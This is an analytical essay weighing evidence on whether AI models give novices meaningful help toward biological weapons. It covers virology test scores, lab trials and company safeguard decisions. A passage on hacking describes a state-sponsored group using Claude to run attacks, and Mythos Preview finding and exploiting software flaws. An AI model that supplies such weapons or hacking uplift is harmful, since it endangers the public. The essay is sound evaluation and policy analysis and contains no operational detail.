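Anthropic and OpenAI based their verdicts largely on tests they had designed or commissioned. In tests run by outside researchers, novices with AI models usually do far better than novices with only the internet on tasks done at a computer, but the one large laboratory trial found no clear advantage.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that featured in the survey of experts and superforecasters. The questions avoid explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent AI model, treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

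Each question on the test lists between four and ten statements, and the answer has to identify all the true ones, according to Zhang and colleagues, who used the test in their own study. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000, so even a score of 25% takes knowledge. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, averaged about 22%.

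OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. Luca Righetti, a researcher who later helped run the large laboratory trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. The comparison somewhat understates what virologists can do, because in real life they can ask a colleague and take longer than half an hour.

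GPT-5 and Grok 4 later did about as well as o3 on the questions that don't require images. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed its model among the highest scorers on those questions, where experts got 21.1%. They make up only 107 of the full test's 279 questions, so they leave out most of the problems a person would have to diagnose by sight.

When models did worse than experts on these tests, a company could cite a low score as a reason to think the risk was small. Righetti points out that models now beat experts on most such tests, so the tests can no longer rule out the danger. They also can't establish that the danger is real, because no novices take part.

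### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with only the internet scored 5.1%, close to what guessing would achieve on the shortest questions. Those who could also use AI models scored 27.7%, higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, access to models raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. On a molecular biology test, experts outscored novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

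This study's overall figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the increase in accuracy. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues estimated that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, so most answers were still wrong. That increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four and the accuracy by about three and a half.

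The novices often didn't know which of their answers were wrong. When participants with AI models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste weeks.

On one long virology task, access to models made no significant difference. Participants with models averaged 53.4%, and those without them averaged 58.2%. For this task, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that documents the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because novices no longer had to find the right source. If so, the result supports Amodei's idea that models help by gathering scattered knowledge, and suggests that they help much less once someone has the right document. But the result is weak evidence for either point, because the researchers had accidentally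 left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

The study has other limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI. They knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Among participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards, but this doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop someone who openly wanted a weapon.

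The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with a task closer to laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which novices wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for novices with AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Instructions counted as feasible if they scored at least five out of ten on a marking scheme, because a lower score meant that something essential was missing. AISI had checked the scheme by testing selected instructions in a laboratory.

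AISI didn't report how many people in each group succeeded, and the practical meaning of the ratio depends on those numbers. If 5% of the internet group wrote feasible instructions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 20% of the AI group did. If 20% of the internet group did, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. The participants only wrote instructions, and nobody asked them to carry out the steps.

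### The trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, for the research non-profit Active Site. The funders, including the AI companies' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers publicly registered their main measure of success before the participants started work.

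Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to a group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so classifier blocking can't explain the result.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't study at home. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial. These are the shares of each group that completed each task, as given in the trial team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

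| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The last row was the main measure, and its difference of a single person is easily due to chance.

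The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either, though the cell task came closest. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at the cell task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that models helped, but the researchers did not adjust for comparing several tasks, and they used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit.

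They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead at every step. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

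The AI group fell behind the internet group only at the last step of the DNA task, and that decided the main result. Fourteen people in the AI group and nine in the internet group produced the virus, but only four of the fourteen also completed the DNA task, compared with five of the nine. To pass, a participant had to assemble two separate pieces of DNA without errors. In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA work. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to order the right ones.

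Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI models lowered their estimates of how much the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A trial with 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and there were only nine successes in the whole trial, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

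After the trial, the researchers calculated its chance of detecting a benefit from AI, given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the chance would have been only 36%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

People with AI models were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to about two and a half times as likely. It does give good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 made success five or ten times as likely.

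In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold improvement on the core tasks, with a narrower range of 0.69 to 2.35. They estimated a 78% probability that models helped at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but they chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded. The estimate also includes tasks such as measuring liquids, which matter less to someone making a virus.

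Even so, the result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast was 27% success with AI models, but the actual figure was 5%. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 40% with models and 30% without. They overestimated the novices' own ability even more than the models' help, which is a reason for caution when experts judge how easily a beginner could do their job.

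### Two smaller sources of laboratory evidence

Before Hong and colleagues published their results, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, ran a similar but much smaller experiment (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an earlier OpenAI model. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without.

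If o1 had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, and the totals after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes for the internet group but its counts add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured an effect. They argue that studies like theirs should concentrate on how AI helps or fails. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

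AISI is more positive about its own laboratory work. It says that in its internal studies, novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (those that involve handling liquids and living material), and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI published no numbers with this claim and didn't mention a comparison group, so readers can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without a model. The link between use and success may also reflect persistence, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. In Hong and colleagues' cell task, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed.

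### Why written tests and laboratory trials can disagree

Part of the disagreement may be statistical, because a written test yields many answers from each person, while the main measure in the laboratory trial yielded one success or failure per person after eight weeks of work. Starting from 5% accuracy, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' range corresponds to multiplying novices' success by about 2.4. The high end of the laboratory range is 2.6. A model that made novices two and a half times as successful in both settings would fall just inside both ranges.

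The rest probably reflects differences between answering questions and doing experiments. A test question already describes the problem, whereas a novice looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and put them into words. A photograph might help, and by mid-2025 AISI had found models that outperformed experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures, but 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

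Tests also give credit for each correct answer, but in the laboratory the models' good advice on growing cells did not help someone who then followed bad advice about DNA. AISI had found the same weakness in its own tests, where models could retrieve the right DNA sequences from databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

The main dispute is over how many of the novices' failures came from the models' bad advice and how many from a lack of manual skill. More accurate models could make a large difference if bad advice was the main cause, but might change little if it was lack of skill.

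In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that researchers from SecureBio and RAND had reviewed the trial's chat records and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Participants were therefore not held back only by a lack of tacit knowledge. A few days earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak had argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on beginners' inexperience.

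They could be right about the skills, and the novices' success with cell culture partly supports their view. But the virologists who badly overestimated the novices also had plenty of laboratory experience. Only 12% of the people working without AI produced even a harmless virus, though they had a fully equipped laboratory and were given the materials. Inexperience was a substantial barrier in the summer of 2025, at least over 156 hours of work, but an attacker could spend much longer.

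### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

The laboratory trial ended four weeks after Amodei's forecast window opened. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The result therefore can't show what a novice could do with the models Anthropic and OpenAI were selling by July 2026.

There are good reasons to expect those models to be more useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The AI group had lost its lead on this part of the work. If better advice had let even half of the fourteen people who produced the virus also complete the DNA task, seven would have finished all three core tasks instead of four.

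Software built around the models is improving as well. Chan and colleagues note that a model can do more when it is able to plan its work and use other programs. Hong and colleagues name one such system for biology that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences. People are also gaining practice with AI, and a novice in 2026 may know to send a model a photograph or to check one model's answer against another's.

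Correct advice helps only if a novice asks for it, believes it and can carry it out. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters predicted a median of only 7% success for an AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have correctly learned how hard laboratory work is for novices, or they may have overreacted to one small trial. Experts and superforecasters had badly misjudged how soon models would match top virologists on the written test.

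Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In his METR post, Righetti argues that researchers should run a new trial about every six months, since AI companies released four leading models while his team was still collecting data. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Its results were published six months after the last session, so on the same schedule, results from a trial held in the summer of 2026 would not be published until early 2027.

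### Attacks and attempts

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues document a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, in which an AI model gave substantial help. But both groups were running experiments and did not look for real cases, so their papers are not evidence that nobody has tried. A proper search would have to cover court and police records as well as the news, and even then some attempts would remain secret.

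## Did the 2025 activations vindicate the prediction?

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with the models of 2026, so the most visible evidence in Amodei's favour is what the companies did. Anthropic activated ASL-3 just under 22 months after he testified, and OpenAI activated its High safeguards eight weeks later. The timing roughly matches his prediction, but it doesn't show that he was right, because both companies said they had acted without knowing whether the safeguards were needed.

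### The case for Amodei

Both activations came shortly before the window opened, which counts in his favour if the window is a deadline. Most specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the relevant abilities between 2030 and 2040. Anyone who shared their view would have been surprised when two companies acted in the spring and summer of 2025.

OpenAI also had nothing to gain from confirming a prediction by a rival's chief executive. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't "say for sure" that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, called OpenAI's classification a "significant step" and took it to mean that OpenAI saw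 a risk of the model giving novices meaningful help.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not reach their decisions independently. Gryphon Scientific had worked for both by 2023, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio advised Anthropic and tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Signature Science helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks and looked for signs that ChatGPT agent could help design new threats. Because the two companies consulted some of the same experts, they could have made the same mistakes. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic act, and would have looked careless if it had released a comparable model with weaker protections.

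Test results give Amodei firmer support. In 2023 he said that models supplied the hard steps "incompletely and unreliably". On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 59% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the day before the window closed. (It later got 55% for the same model on an updated version of the test.) In Anthropic's planning trial, the AI-assisted group's advantage also grew from one flagship model to the next.

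These results rose, as Amodei expected, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether they rose as fast as he predicted, because he never published the curve he was extrapolating and no public test of this kind covers models from 2023 through 2026. Progress has also been uneven. On Anthropic's two long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 in May 2025. Fourteen months later, Opus 5 scored slightly lower on the first, at 0.80, and higher on the second, at 0.87.

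A higher test score doesn't always mean a more useful model. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave an early version of it and Claude Mythos 5 a harmless 24-hour project with a $10,000 budget, which was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had equalled or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests, but it produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to rank the models, but Anthropic's automated tests had not revealed this weakness. Mythos 5's success still supports Amodei's prediction, since no 2023 model could have managed such a project.

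Amodei's prediction also included a condition about guardrails, which Anthropic and OpenAI met by building safeguards. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't refute him, though it doesn't confirm the danger either. The industry as a whole met the condition only in part. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that not every AI company had installed classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and that nothing required companies to keep them.

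### The case against him

The most obvious objection is that "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "the model can do it". Amodei predicted what models would be able to do, but a company that says it can't rule something out is partly describing the limits of its tests.

Amodei's defenders can answer that the companies had previously been able to rule out the danger. In February 2025 Anthropic was satisfied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of the threshold. Three months later, using much the same tests, it could not conclude the same about Opus 4, which had done better on most of them. They can also point out that Amodei predicted "a substantial risk" in his testimony, and that being unable to exclude a danger comes close to that.

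The comparison between the two models is a good argument, but the argument from the word "risk" sets too low a standard. If a risk counts as having arrived whenever nobody can rule it out, a company could make the prediction come true by running bad tests. Amodei claimed that models would supply the missing knowledge, so only evidence about what they can supply is relevant to his claim.

More than a year of further testing did not settle the matter. Anthropic made its firmest statement about novices on 1 September 2026, five weeks after Amodei's deadline, when it judged in the summary of a long document that Claude Mythos 5.1 can help them with known weapons. It hedged this one apparent finding in the body of the document, where it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold" and that its automated results support the view that Mythos 5.1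 "may" cross it. It had used the same words about full confidence for Opus 5 in July.

Anthropic leaves the question open because it considers determining precisely whether a model has crossed a threshold "less consequential" once the protections for that threshold are in place. It said it may therefore discuss the matter in less detail. For Opus 5, it ran no expert red teaming and no trials with human participants in biology. This is a sensible use of safety resources, since the answer wouldn't change the protections. But it makes the prediction harder to score, because the company with the most evidence no longer needs to determine whether its chief executive was right.

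Anthropic could also decide the outcome, because its chief executive made the forecast and the company then wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results. It issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, according to its record of changes. One took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 activation.

The threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds had the same wording on 22 May as in October 2024, which is evidence against the suspicion that the date raises. Anthropic also gave its planning trial a cut-off for serious danger that even a perfect score couldn't reach, and published a result for Opus 4 that fell within its own acceptable limit. It would have been unlikely to do either if it had wanted its tests to prove Amodei right. Outsiders have found large effects too, including the UK's AI Security Institute in its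 study of novices writing laboratory instructions. None of this suggests that Anthropic rigged the tests, but Anthropic still decides what "significantly assist" means, and people can interpret an ambiguous result in their employer's favour without being dishonest.

An activation also depends on how cautious a company is and on when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, and a decision a company would probably have made anyway is weak evidence about the model.

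A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how little evidence the activations provide of real danger. Suppose Anthropic had a 95% chance of activating ASL-3 if Opus 4 could give novices significant help, and a 75% chance if it couldn't. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of real danger from 50% to only 56%. If OpenAI's decision had the same odds and were fully independent, the two together would raise it to 62%. By contrast, if a company activated safeguards for 90% of its dangerous models and only 10% of its safe ones, a single activation would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. Anthropic's account of its own planning puts it much closer to the first case.

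Activations can come too late as well as too early. OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. SecureBio found ChatGPT agent roughly equal to o3, except that the agent was better at tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing many sources. OpenAI had kept o3 below the High threshold, but if the agent belonged above it, o3 may have too, unless the agent's better research skills made the difference. The activation dates are therefore weak evidence about when any capability arrived, and critics can't use them to show that it arrived late or never.

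The companies' later actions are harder to explain as practice. Anthropic expanded its safeguards a year later, blocking nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5. It would have had little reason to do so if it had only wanted to practise using them. The expansion suggests that its staff had become more worried about what the models could do, though it doesn't show that they were right to worry.

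### Amodei's own assessments in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, 30 months after his testimony. He said Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 indicated that models "may already be providing substantial uplift in several relevant areas". He estimated that they perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success. He also thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a technical degree in another field through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

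This careful statement includes a concession. With six months left, he was still describing models as approaching the ability to help with an entire weapon, whereas in his testimony he had spoken of "all the missing pieces".

The estimate of a doubling or tripling is harder to accept. Anthropic's closest published figures come from its planning trial, where participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. That ratio compares marks for written plans, and every plan contained critical errors, so all of them might have failed if followed as written, with or without AI. Anthropic may have other, unreleased measurements. But the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published the month after the essay, fit a doubling much better than a tripling, which lies just outside their range. They are also consistent with no improvement at all.

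Amodei also accused sceptics of changing their argument. He wrote that in 2023 they said everything an attacker could learn from a model was already on Google, and that when this became untenable, they "retreated" to saying that models couldn't help with a whole project. He thought that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" providing more than Google on some steps. RAND's planning trial, published in January 2024, found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Amodei could still be right, because a model might add something on a few steps without improving the plan as a whole. But the public evidence from that time doesn't justify "clearly", and the sceptics' second objection was a good one regardless of when they first made it.

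He thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that few people who want to commit mass murder would choose biology. He called this "very flimsy protection", since someone only has to choose it once. He also noted that attackers had already used language models, "just not with biology".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay on regulation, Amodei wrote that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". He added, "I believe that biological risks may soon follow".

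The June sentence is hard to reconcile with the January essay. If models were already doubling an attacker's chance of success in mid-2025, biological risks had arrived, and it makes little sense to say a year later that they may soon follow. Amodei evidently saw no conflict, because a footnote to the sentence refers readers to the January essay for his views on biological risk.

The most charitable explanation is that he was describing different things. In January he was estimating what a model without safeguards could do for an attacker. In June he was comparing biology with cybersecurity, where models had already found serious weaknesses in real software and governments were responding. By that standard, a risk arrives when it starts to disrupt the world, and biological risk had not done so.

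This explanation defends the two essays but weakens the testimony. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei told Senator Blumenthal that biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Weeks before the three years were up, he was still placing them in the future. He could fairly reply that his prediction assumed there would be no guardrails, and that Anthropic and others had since built some, but he didn't say in the June passage that the guardrails had delayed the risks. Elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here", and he included biological weapons among the four dangers for which he wanted compulsory testing. The essay doesn't make clear whether he thought the biological danger had arrived.

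Amodei's account of the earlier warning had also become vaguer. In June he recalled that Anthropic had already understood in 2023 and 2024 that AI "might in the future" be able to make biological weapons and so endanger millions of people. He left out the timeframe of two to three years, which was the part of the warning that could be proved wrong.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are to make them sound powerful. Some also suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would burden competitors.

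The most commonly cited precedent is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until later that year. Amodei co-wrote the announcement, as Patel reminded him when raising the comparison in 2023.

Amodei answered that he had far more evidence this time. He also recalled that OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, had admitted that it might be unnecessary, and had aimed to establish a norm of caution. He compared it to the 1970s Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA before they knew whether there were any. He thought that people had judged OpenAI by its reputation for hype as well as its words, and he wondered whether the public can take in any message more complicated than "this thing right here is dangerous".

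Amodei was right that the hedged warning about GPT-2 had been remembered as an unhedged one, and the same thing happened to his testimony. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic took a precaution in May 2025, said it might not be needed, and hoped to learn from the experience. But Amodei had already helped to raise one alarm that came to nothing, over GPT-2, and a wide margin of error doesn't make an alarm more likely to be correct. The biggest difference between the two cases is that OpenAI dropped its precaution within months, while Anthropic kept its protections and applied them to a series of later models, though it had reserved the right to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further tests cleared the model.

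Amodei wrote that the classifiers behind those protections account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. That spending is some evidence that Anthropic believes the danger is real, since it could have issued the same warnings without paying for classifiers. But the expense also gives Anthropic a reason to want regulation. Amodei worried about a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company can lower its costs by removing its classifiers while the others keep theirs. A law requiring every company to have them would end Anthropic's cost disadvantage, so Amodei could sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from such a law.

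His regulatory proposals are similarly ambiguous. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of all models above a certain computing-power threshold, and for government authority to block a release. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its policy proposals. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. The rules might also be hardest on companies that release downloadable models, which can't be recalled, and Anthropic doesn't release its Claude models that way. On the other hand, the government could block Anthropic's own releases, and the California and New York laws that the company supported exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million, which makes those laws a poor way to keep out start-ups.

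Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has been too gentle about the dangers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the January essay consistent with Amodei's earlier statements but objected that it did not call for strong enough action. He also complained that Anthropic had used its preference for narrowly targeted rules to fight SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill, which a company that wanted any regulation it could get would have supported without reservations. But a company could also find it convenient to warn about dangers in general while resisting particular rules, so Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't settle its motives.

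Even a proven motive would not make the warning false, but it would affect how much weight to give evidence that only Anthropic can see. Novices' scores in the AI Security Institute's study don't depend on what Anthropic wants, but accepting the unpublished trend from 2023 and Anthropic's overall judgment of Mythos 5.1 requires a lot of trust in the company.

The charge could become much stronger if internal messages from 2023 showed that Anthropic's leaders privately thought the danger remote, or if the company's unpublished scores turned out to be nearly flat from one model to the next. It would also count against Anthropic if it loosened its biological safeguards after losing customers to a rival, without new evidence that they were unnecessary. The charge would become weaker if the 2023 scores showed the steep rise that Amodei described, or if outsiders with full access and no financial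 tie to the company independently reached its conclusions. Anthropic has also sometimes published results that undercut its own warnings, which weakens the charge. For instance, it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only "limited" help to attackers who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons. On the public evidence, Anthropic had something to gain from its warnings and seems to have believed them.

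### Scoring the four readings

The activations themselves do little to decide any of the four readings of Amodei's claim. Other evidence bears on them more directly.

The evidence is strongest for Reading A, that a model without safeguards can supply the hard steps. The best models now answer difficult troubleshooting questions far better than most virologists, so they can supply many things that a search engine couldn't in 2023. But Amodei's prediction covered "all the missing pieces", and a model that scores 59% still gets about two in five questions wrong. Nobody has published a test against Anthropic's secret list of those pieces.

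Reading B, that access to a model measurably raises a novice's chance of success, holds for written work but is still an open question for laboratory work. Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 suggests one reason better models might still help beginners less than expected. The model sometimes got the scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

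The most interesting evidence on Reading C, that more people have the practical ability to mount a large attack, comes from a defensive exercise in the same round of tests. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

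If that result is typical, models let trained biologists do good work outside their speciality, so the number of people capable of an attack could grow even if complete novices gain nothing. But the exercise was very small, had no comparison group without AI, and produced only a written plan. Anthropic published it after the window had closed, although biology experts who tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, which came out in June.

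Reading D, that someone attacks or seriously tries to, is the easiest to judge from public evidence, and Amodei never predicted it.

| Reading | Best evidence | Verdict at 25 July 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a model without safeguards can supply the hard steps | Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on virology troubleshooting, against about 22% for experts | Largely true for many steps, but not shown for "all the missing pieces" | Moderate |
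| B: access to a model measurably raises a novice's chance of success | Large gains on written tasks, but no clear gain in the one large laboratory trial, which used 2025 models | Undecided for laboratory work | High that it is undecided, low about the eventual answer |
| C: more people have the practical ability to mount a large attack | Anthropic's judgment in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Plausible, but not shown | Low |
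| D: someone carries out an attack or makes a serious attempt | Amodei's statement in January 2026 that attackers had used language models, but not with biology | No publicly known case, and not something he predicted | Fairly high, though an attempt could have stayed secret |

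## How did the leaders' other timing claims turn out?

Amodei stressed biological risk most in 2023, but he and his company also gave dates for hacking, autonomous AI and their own safeguards. The outcome of the hacking claim is clearer than that of the biological one, which is still undecided for laboratory work. His predictions about chatbots and programming are a further test of how well he judged the pace of AI progress.

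### Hacking

Amodei's written testimony named cybersecurity alongside biology as a field where AI systems "could be misused on a grand scale" in two to three years, so the window for this claim is also 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. He was less sure of it than of the biology claim. Elsewhere in the testimony he wrote only that Anthropic suspected people might misuse AI in much the same way for hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology, and at the hearing he didn't mention AI-assisted hacking as one of the dangers. He also had no study to cite, since Anthropic's six months of expert testing had been about biology.

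Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, a post from October 2024, gave some evidence. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, Claude 2 solved 1.96% in October 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% a year later. Anthropic's testers also found that the latest models could already help with a broad range of hacking tasks. Anthropic referred to the earlier warning of real risks "within 2-3 years" and said it believed it was now "substantially closer" to them. It deserves some credit for not moving the window, because a two-to-three-year forecast that restarts every year can't be proved wrong.

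About seven weeks after the window opened, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. That November, it reported that the attackers had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. People stepped in mainly for important decisions. Claude also made things up, including login details that didn't work. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

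In cybersecurity, a state-sponsored group carried out an attack with substantial help from Claude. No comparable biological attack is known. Amodei had warned that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc", but this group was probably skilled already and belonged to that set before it used Claude.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose model that found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into more elaborate attacks. Anthropic gave access to only a few major technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that models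 could already carry out sophisticated hacking throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a marked advance in February 2026.

Many specialists thought the alarm was excessive. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that people in cybersecurity had reacted in a more measured way than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that much still depended on how well people could direct the models and check the models' results. It added that, in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks.

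That last point supports the 2023 prediction, though it weakens the case that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. Amodei hadn't said Anthropic would build the dangerous model, and two companies with the same capability are better evidence of a general trend than one.

Outside tests found that Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" when performance was already improving quickly, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

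The trend was also getting steeper. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or increasing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster rate.

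These findings are easier to trust than the biological ones because researchers can test hacking directly, by attacking a copy of a program without hurting anyone. Each attack either works or fails, and researchers can repeat it many times in a day, whereas the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks to produce nine successes.

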